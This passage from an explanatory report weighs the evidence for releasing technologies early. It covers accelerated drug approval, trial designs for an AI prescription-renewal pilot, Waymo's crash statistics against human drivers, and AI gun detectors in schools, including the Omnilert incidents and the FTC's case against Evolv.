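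Some patients gained years of life from this route. Imatinib reached the US market through it in 2001 and turned a usually fatal leukaemia into a disease that most patients can live with for decades.

Confirmatory trials are often late. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had missed their original completion dates, four by more than five years. From 2018 to 2021, public insurance programmes spent over $18 billion on drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue. A company earns money from the drug while the trial is unfinished and may lose the product if the results are bad, so it has little reason to hurry.

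Completed trials have given mixed results. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017.

| Outcome after more than five years | Uses of cancer drugs |
|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still undecided | 7 |

Only 20 of the 46 cases had trials showing that patients lived longer or better. Some of the 29 conversions were therefore based on another substitute measure, such as the time before a tumour grows.

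A failed trial doesn't always end sales quickly. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. A large confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

This record partly supports both sides. Most of the cancer uses kept their approval, and patients gained access to them years earlier than they otherwise would have. Withdrawals were also more common than the history of devices would suggest. But the promised evidence often came late, and in more than half of the cancer cases it had not shown the benefit that patients care about most.

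AI makers could get trial results faster than drug companies. A cancer trial may take years to measure survival, whereas a trial of AI prescription renewals could count missed doses within months, using data that pharmacies already collect. But there is less reason to accept serious risks with renewals. Many people who receive drugs under accelerated approval are gravely ill and have few other options, while most people who need a renewal can get one from a doctor, though some wait a long time.

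### What would make an early release a real test

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. These rules address the main weakness in accelerated approval's record, which is that companies have less incentive to finish a trial once they can sell the drug. The same principle could be applied to AI pilots.

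| | TEMPO | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | No general requirement announced | None |
| Pass marks | None announced | Measures named, but no pass marks |
| Rule for stopping | Unclear at launch | State can end the pilot at any time, for any reason |
| Deadline | Maker proposes a date for seeking authorisation | 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more |
| Limit on exposure | About ten makers in each of four areas | 250 patients, then 1,000, then no limit |

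A comparison group is the most important addition, and it need not be expensive. Utah could randomly assign people who request a renewal to the AI or to the usual route, with doctors still checking the AI's decisions. Suppose that 20 percent of patients on the usual route go without their medicine for at least a week, that the AI would cut this to 15 percent, and that independent doctors would judge 3 percent of ordinary renewals unsuitable. With about 1,150 patients in each group, the trial would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. If the AI were no worse than doctors, the trial would also have about an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase of 2 unsuitable renewals per 100. The trial would need about 2,300 patients in total, less than twice the number whose renewals doctors must already check in the first two phases.

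In TEMPO, clinics could start using a device at different times, in random order, as hospital wards could have done with the sepsis alarm. Clinics still waiting would be the comparison group, and every clinic would eventually get the device.

Officials who have the power to stop a pilot may still find reasons to continue if they have publicly backed it, and a company can always promise a fix. Utah could therefore agree in advance to pause its pilot when independent doctors find a fourth dangerous renewal among the first 250. If the true rate of dangerous renewals were 1 in 200, this rule would pause the pilot needlessly about 4 percent of the time. If the rate were 3 in 100, it would pause the pilot about 94 percent of the time.

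The people who count the errors should not work for the company, and they need to look for harm instead of waiting for reports. For prescription renewals, they could call a random sample of patients after 90 days and check hospital records for bleeds, falls and other likely complications. A few hundred calls would also show how many harms the company had missed.

A product should return to an earlier phase if an update could change its risks. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, on the danger of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original product received. A clean record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system would be safe with insulin. A doctor should check every renewal of newly added drugs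 at first, even if the older ones have reached a later phase.

Finally, a deadline works only if something happens when it passes. Utah's agreement is better than TEMPO on this point, because the legal protection ends after 12 months unless the state extends it. But the 12 months began in October 2025, about ten weeks before the first patients could use the service, and the pilot was still in its first phase in August. An extension should depend on the results of a comparison that the state and Doctronic agree on beforehand. Utah has about 40 proposals for further pilots to consider and could write that condition into each new agreement before the first patient enrols.

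## Driverless cars, whose gravest harms are too rare to measure before release

In Utah, doctors could check the AI's decision before a patient took a tablet, but a driverless car acts within a fraction of a second, among pedestrians and drivers who never agreed to take part in a trial. Companies can learn a lot from simulations and closed tracks, but only driving on public roads can show directly how often the cars hurt people. Measuring how often they kill people takes a huge amount of driving, because even human drivers rarely kill anyone on a given trip.

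### How far a fleet would have to drive

Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy research organisation, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. This is the 3/*n* rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

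Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so driving that far without a death would be good evidence that a driverless fleet is safer. But a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of doing so. After one death, it would have to reach 435 million miles without another to provide equally strong evidence.

Showing that the cars are modestly better takes far more driving. The last row of the table gives how far a fleet that is 20 percent better must drive to have an 80 percent chance of proving that it is better at all.

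| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single case, to show a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles for a fleet that is 20 percent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and a fleet with a 20 percent lower death rate would cause about 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so a gap of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance. Over 275 million miles, the expected counts are 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. Showing a 5 percent reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, while showing an 80 percent reduction would take about 580 million.

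These figures assume that neither the cars nor human drivers change, but both do. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024. Driverless cars change faster, because companies keep updating the software. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher who accepts RAND's conclusion but points out that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Strictly, the count of miles would have to restart after each major update.

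Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show driverless cars are safe before release through test driving alone. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The company compares them with human drivers in the same areas, using police crash records and official mileage for ordinary streets. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

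The table includes crashes regardless of who caused them. The crash counts and confidence intervals are calculated from Waymo's published figures with the human rate taken as exact, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about that rate.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
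| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The benefit varies by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |

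Rear-end crashes fell least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers cause most of them by running into the driverless car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless cars from all companies that report to the federal government. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck other vehicles. For human drivers, the two happen equally often.

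Injuries and airbag deployments are therefore well measured, but deaths are not. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found that 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than RAND's figure partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

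Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes, both in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault. If those were the only two, human drivers would still match that record by chance about 6 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

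Waymo also uses simulation to estimate how its cars would affect deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but it can't reveal new kinds that driverless cars might cause.

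### Whether the human baseline is fair

Companies must report tiny scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, dealt with this problem differently. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

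On that measure, Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent interval 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than the human rate. The study was too small to settle some questions, such as whether Waymo crashes with cyclists less often than human drivers do. Its three crashes with cyclists are consistent with a rate anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer data on cyclists are much more reassuring.

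The two analyses give different injury crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest presumably comes from location, since IIHS included the wider urban area and Waymo concentrates on the dense streets where its cars drive. The choice of baseline mainly affects the estimated size of the benefit. Waymo's current injury rate is still about 70 percent lower than the IIHS rate for all cities with Waymo's correction applied.

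Waymo's injury record also looks better because nearly half of its cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes did. The IIHS data support this reply. The 81 percent reduction in injury crashes would still have been about 74 percent if crashes of empty cars had injured someone as often as crashes of occupied ones.

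A more basic criticism is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026), a transport news site, called the bar "way too low". Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. A fleet would need about 600 million death-free miles to show that it matches that standard, more than twice RAND's figure.

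Waymo answers that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive. It has made one stricter comparison, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent lower than for recent models, which have better safety equipment. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state safety officials objects to the opposite double standard, in which people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

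The right comparator depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the average human driver, because it wants to know what will happen on its streets, and the drivers whom robotaxis replace include tired and distracted ones. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be a closer match, but Waymo says no public data exist for them. An engineer deciding whether a crash reveals a fault should ask what a careful driver would have done, because a low average does not excuse a mistake that the company could fix.

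None of this evidence applies to other companies. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, points out that federal crash reports omit mileage and that only one company has published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Waymo's record on city streets is also weak evidence of how safe its cars would be in snow or on fast rural roads.

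### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Efficacy for a driverless taxi means completing trips without obstructing other people, and crash statistics barely measure it. A car that never leaves the depot has a perfect crash record. Waymo says that its data cover the hazard of a car stopping unexpectedly in the road, but only if a collision follows, so they leave out a car that blocks a fire engine for five minutes without hitting anything.

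On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

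A sensible precaution, such as stopping to ask for help, can fail this way. Suppose that 1,000 cars each meet a dark signal after every five minutes of driving and ask for help, and that remote workers can answer 50 requests a minute. The workers need 20 minutes to answer every car once, so each car spends five of every 20 minutes driving and the other 15 stuck at a junction. The same workers would cope easily on a normal day, when only a few cars need help. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't depend on a shared group of workers to get moving again.

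Pulling over can be dangerous too. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally safe after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

American drivers must generally stop, and stay stopped, while a school bus is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these incidents happened after an update that Waymo had expected to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt, so a count of injuries would not include them.

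Waymo therefore can't solve both problems by making its cars generally bolder or more cautious. Bolder cars would clear junctions faster in a power cut but might pass more buses. Someone has to count both kinds of error, as with the hospital alarm's threshold. The company's logs already record where each car stopped and for how long, so it could publish the share of trips completed, the minutes its cars spent blocking a lane and the number of times they delayed an emergency vehicle. It could also simulate a power cut with a realistic number of remote workers. Doubt about obstruction is much harder to excuse than doubt about deaths, because a company can reduce it without waiting for its cars to drive millions of miles.

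### The case for releasing cars that are slightly safer

RAND's second study, *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), was about how waiting for much better cars would affect road deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared a policy that allows driverless cars for consumer use once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They used a computer model to total the road deaths over time in 500 scenarios, which varied in when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve.

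Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the scenarios, and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In some scenarios, early release saved hundreds of thousands more lives.

A simplified version shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year. Driverless cars cover 10 percent of all miles in their first decade on the market and 40 percent in their second. If released early, they are on average 40 percent safer than human drivers in the first decade and 80 percent safer in the second. The alternative is to wait ten years and release them when they are 80 percent safer. The table shows the lives saved under each option.

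| | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release, and the cars improve | 16,000 | 128,000 | 144,000 |
| Early release, but the cars stay only 10 percent safer | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Early release, but a backlash holds the cars to 5 percent of miles in the second decade | 16,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Wait for cars that are 80 percent safer | 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

Most of the benefit in the first row comes from the second decade, when more people are using much safer cars because sales started earlier. The argument for early release therefore depends on the cars improving and the public continuing to accept them. If the cars don't improve, early release saves fewer lives than waiting.

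Evidence on whether safety improves after release is mixed. Airbags, which Scanlon and colleagues offer as a precedent, got better after release. They had killed 320 people by the start of 2009 but saved an estimated 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but with only 63 crashes in the two years, chance could explain the drop. Waymo pools results from all its software versions, which makes the totals more precise but hides any trend. The company has managed to keep crash rates low while expanding into busier areas, but this falls short of the steep improvement the model requires if cars start out only 10 percent safer.

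RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public anger after an early crash could stop the whole industry. Crashes did end two programmes. Uber shut down its driverless car project after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise stopped driverless operations weeks after the dragging incident. But the industry survived, and Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

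Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose human drivers would kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while driverless cars would kill 60 and 30. The cars would be 10 percent safer overall but 50 percent more dangerous to pedestrians, who don't benefit from the ride. A release rule should therefore require that the cars not increase the risk to any major group of road users. Waymo's record suggests it would meet this condition, at least for injuries, since injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80 percent.

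Nobody could confirm before release that a car met the 10 percent standard in the second RAND study. By the first study's method, a fleet 10 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles before anyone could show that it caused fewer deaths, which would take a hundred cars more than 2,000 years. A regulator who adopted the standard would therefore be relying on simulations, injury rates and the company's judgement. That is a reason to release a few cars first and expand as the evidence on injuries comes in.

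### How regulators proceed in 2026

California comes closest to this approach. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The state's utilities commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. As with staged releases in medicine, early failures affect fewer people.

| | Before release | Standard | After release |
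|---|---|---|---|
| California | Separate permits for each stage | No required crash rate | The state can restrict or suspend a permit |
| US federal government | No approval of how well the car drives | No "unreasonable risk" to safety | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Britain | Government authorisation | At least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver | Continued monitoring, with power to suspend authorisation |

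The stages work only if a company has to learn enough in each one. In 2025 the DMV proposed that companies test ordinary cars for at least 50,000 miles per stage. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 30 times the reported rate for human drivers. That is enough to reveal gross faults but not to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. California's power to reverse a decision has mattered more. The utilities commission let Cruise expand its paid service in August 2023, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits that October, three weeks after the dragging incident.

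The federal government relies on evidence gathered after release. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, but Fraade-Blanar explained in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (2020) that those standards did not address automated driving. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes, and it can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update. When Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over the school buses, it could correct the whole fleet without taking cars to a garage. But a recall addresses a fault only after people have been exposed to it, and the incidents in Austin after the first update show that someone needs to check the repair.

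The agency raised the damage threshold for crash reports in June 2025, which saves researchers from sorting through reports of minor scrapes. It still doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the public can't calculate the crash rate of a company that keeps its mileage private. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones.

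Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard. It requires safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a phrase close to the one British law uses to define careless driving. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from 2026. Under this standard, a car's mistake can't be excused on the grounds that drunk drivers do worse. But Koopman's estimate implies that using death rates to test whether a car meets the standard would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so officials will have to judge much of a car's behaviour in specific situations, such as approaching a stopped bus or a traffic light that is out.

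On the present evidence, it is reasonable for cities to let Waymo operate despite uncertainty about its death rate. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, serious crashes rarely go unnoticed, and the alternative is human drivers, who kill nearly 40,000 Americans a year. Cities have much less reason to trust a newcomer that won't publish its mileage. California could require every company with a driverless permit to report its mileage and the time its cars spend blocking traffic, and let a company add cars only after it has shown that its remote workers could cope with a citywide power cut.

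## Gun detection in schools, where claims were checked only after sale

A company needs a permit to run driverless taxis in California, but it can sell gun detection systems to American schools without regulatory approval. Shootings, like fatal crashes, are too rare for a school to learn from its own experience whether a product prevents them, so school districts rely mostly on what sellers tell them. A federal regulator challenged one seller's claims only after the company's scanners were in more than 800 schools.

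### Two products and what their makers promised

Some companies sell software that checks security camera footage for guns in plain sight. One of them, Omnilert, connects its software to a school's existing cameras, and the software alerts staff when an object looks like a gun. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported that the product could also lock doors and notify the police automatically. Omnilert promised to turn passive cameras into "early warning and active prevention systems", according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville*.

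Walk-through scanners screen people for hidden weapons. The best-known model is Express, from the Massachusetts company Evolv Technologies. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The company also said Express was faster and more accurate than a metal detector and would cut labour costs by 70 percent.

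Price helps explain why a district might choose cameras. Baltimore County, Maryland, tried metal detectors in three schools and found them expensive and hard to staff, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023). The detectors cost about $132,000 per entrance, so equipping one entrance at each of the county's 176 schools would have cost about $23 million. The county paid Omnilert $2.6 million for three years of its camera-based system. But unlike metal detectors, cameras can't detect a gun in a backpack.

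### A missed gun in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a classmate, wounded others and then killed himself. The school district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's gun detection software, which raised no alarm before the shooting.

District officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras, Musa reported for CNN. Omnilert said its software "did not malfunction in any way", in a statement that WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting* prints in full. The district had connected the software to about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert believes the gunman kept the weapon hidden until he started shooting. The software later detected police officers' guns through the same camera,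 which the company cites as proof that the system worked. A student the gunman shot in the arm has sued Omnilert.

If Omnilert is right, the software had the efficacy its maker claimed, but the installation had little effectiveness. The district could have found the gap in coverage by telling the police, having somebody carry a replica gun around the empty building, and noting where the software missed it. Full coverage might still have made little difference at Antioch. When an attacker hides his gun until he fires, camera software can give at most a few seconds' warning. It could be more useful against someone who walks across a car park with a rifle. A buyer needs to know how often attackers show their guns early enough for an alert to help, which a test of the software's accuracy doesn't measure.

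### A false alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was sitting outside with friends after football practice and had just eaten a bag of Doritos. He told The Baltimore Banner that police officers arrived, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the empty bag.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert sent an alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 trained reviewers had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officers arrived at 7:23.

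Omnilert blamed the false alert on the lighting and the look of the bag, but the state's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, according to The Baltimore Banner. Fifteen people had received the alert. The principal had opened the video and enlarged the image, which could have hidden the cancellation message. The district said it had trained its administrators to use the system but gave investigators no attendance records for the training.

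School officials said at the time that the software had worked as intended. That was fair to say of the software, which was designed to flag doubtful objects for people to check, but the whole system also includes the people who receive the alerts. A test of the software alone would have missed this fault, while a drill in which the district sent a false alert one evening and watched who called the police might have exposed it.

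The inspector general also reported that Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1 percent had required a call to the police. If there had been 5,000 alerts and someone had wrongly acted on 1 in every 1,000 cancelled alerts, armed officers would have confronted about five innocent people.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects, not a person's race. But software can make more mistakes with darker skin against some backgrounds even if it never receives information about race. The district could check for this by comparing false alarms across groups of students. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be determined by testing the software.

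### The case against Evolv

In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the school's Evolv scanners had reportedly failed to detect. Officials then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. The FTC cited the case in a November 2024 complaint accusing Evolv of deceiving its customers. The agency alleged that Evolv's Express scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles.

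In its complaint, the FTC also disputed that Express was a new kind of product. Evolv had insisted that it sold "weapons detection", not a metal detector. According to the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal. In 2023 Evolv had introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but warned that the scanners would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, which made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

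Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order forbids the company from misrepresenting how well its products work, including their accuracy, speed and labour costs. Evolv also had to let certain school customers cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It made the offer to 65 districts, and five accepted, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) in Education Week.

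The other 60 may have been satisfied, or they may have had no replacement ready or feared telling parents that they were removing a safety measure. The oldest contract had been running for more than two and a half years. These other possible reasons make the low number of cancellations weak evidence that the scanners work, especially since districts rarely learn about weapons the scanners miss.

### Why most alarms are false when guns are rare

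New York City published some of the few independent figures on Evolv's scanners. In summer 2024, police used the scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29 percent. Police found 12 knives and no guns, according to amNewYork's *AI-powered subway weapons scanners found no guns during summer pilot program*. If each knife set off one alarm, 12 of the 130 alarms, or about 9 percent, were correct.

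A false alarm rate of 4 percent sounds low, but it applies to everyone without a weapon, and almost nobody has one. If *p* is the share of people carrying a gun, *s* the share of guns that the scanner catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table uses New York's false alarm rate and supposes that the scanner catches 90 percent of guns.

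| People carrying a gun | Guns caught per million scans | False alarms per million scans | Alarms for each gun caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 42,900 | 49 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 42,900 | 480 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 42,900 | 4,800 |

A scanner that caught every gun would barely change the last column. If 1 person in 10,000 carried a gun, it would still raise 430 alarms for each gun. For half the alarms to be for actual guns, the scanner would have to flag only about 1 in 11,000 people without a gun.

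Suppose a school scans 1,000 students on each of 180 days, and one student brings a gun on one of those days. At New York's rate, staff would deal with 43 false alarms every morning and about 7,700 over the year. If each bag search took a minute, the searches would take 43 minutes a day. If half the students set off the scanner, as the FTC's 50 percent figure seems to mean, the searches would take more than eight hours a day.

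A scanner can be useful even if a high proportion of its alarms are false. Many parents would gladly accept 7,700 bag searches to keep one gun out of a school. False alarms also matter less for scanners than for camera software, because a scanner's false alarm usually leads to a bag search, while a camera's can bring armed police. But frequent false alarms could make staff search carelessly, and the searches only help if the scanner detects guns.

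New York's trial can't show whether it would. The police reported nothing about weapons that passed through undetected, so the scanner's sensitivity is unknown. They also didn't report how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused. Finding no guns could mean that nobody carried one through, that people with guns avoided the scanners, or that the scanners missed them.

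Testers can measure sensitivity without waiting for someone to bring in a gun. If staff carried disabled guns through a scanner 60 times, in different bags and positions, and it caught all of them, the 3/*n* rule would put an upper limit of 5 percent on the miss rate for similar guns and bags. They could run this test in an afternoon. They should also count false alarms at the same setting, because the setting involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the hospital alarm's threshold.

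### What the FTC could not do

Action against false advertising comes late. The stabbing happened in October 2022, the FTC was investigating by October 2023, and it filed its complaint in November 2024. Baltimore's city schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal with Evolv during the investigation, according to Government Technology.

The FTC also needs a claim to challenge, as officials did under the drug law of 1906. If a company claims that its scanner finds all weapons, the FTC can demand evidence, but it has much less to challenge if the company promises only "an additional layer of security." The order against Evolv restricts what the company says about Express, but schools may keep using scanners that miss knives. The order does not require Evolv to show that schools with its scanners are safer than schools without them.

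Disappointed private buyers can buy from someone else, but here the district pays, while students go through the searches and can't easily refuse. Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him. Districts may also lose the choice of whether to screen students. By March 2026 Georgia's House of Representatives had passed a bill requiring weapons detection at school entrances, though it would let schools use ordinary metal detectors. Legislators in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills. Blad quotes the school safety consultant Kenneth Trump, who warns that states may pay for the equipment but leave districts with the continuing costs of software, maintenance and staff.

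### Two sets of rules that require tests beforehand

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test some AI systems before selling them. Its strictest rules for products on the market cover "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems for listed uses in areas such as policing, education and employment. (General-purpose models have separate duties.)

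The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against measures they have chosen in advance. Under *Article 15*, the system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the maker must state in the instructions. The Act sets no figure for accuracy. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, according to the text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

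These rules cover part of efficacy, since a maker has to measure and disclose how often its system is right, but they don't require proof of benefit. A maker could comply by reporting that its scanner catches 90 percent of test guns, without showing that it improves on a metal detector or that the guns it catches justify the searches. Even so, American school districts would have learned more from a published accuracy figure than they did from Evolv's advertising.

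But the high-risk rules may not apply to gun detectors. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains how the Commission interprets the categories. Examples on the Commission's *Law Enforcement* page place systems that detect objects such as weapons outside both the policing and the biometric categories, and similarly treat software that looks for a posture suggesting that someone is holding a weapon. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

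The Commission reasons that such software assesses things, not people. That distinction makes sense for a rule against profiling, but it is a poor way to judge whether software could harm people. Omnilert's alert at Kenwood was about an object, but the police pointed their guns at the student who had been holding it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

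*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued it on 3 April 2025. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic barriers, but it sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

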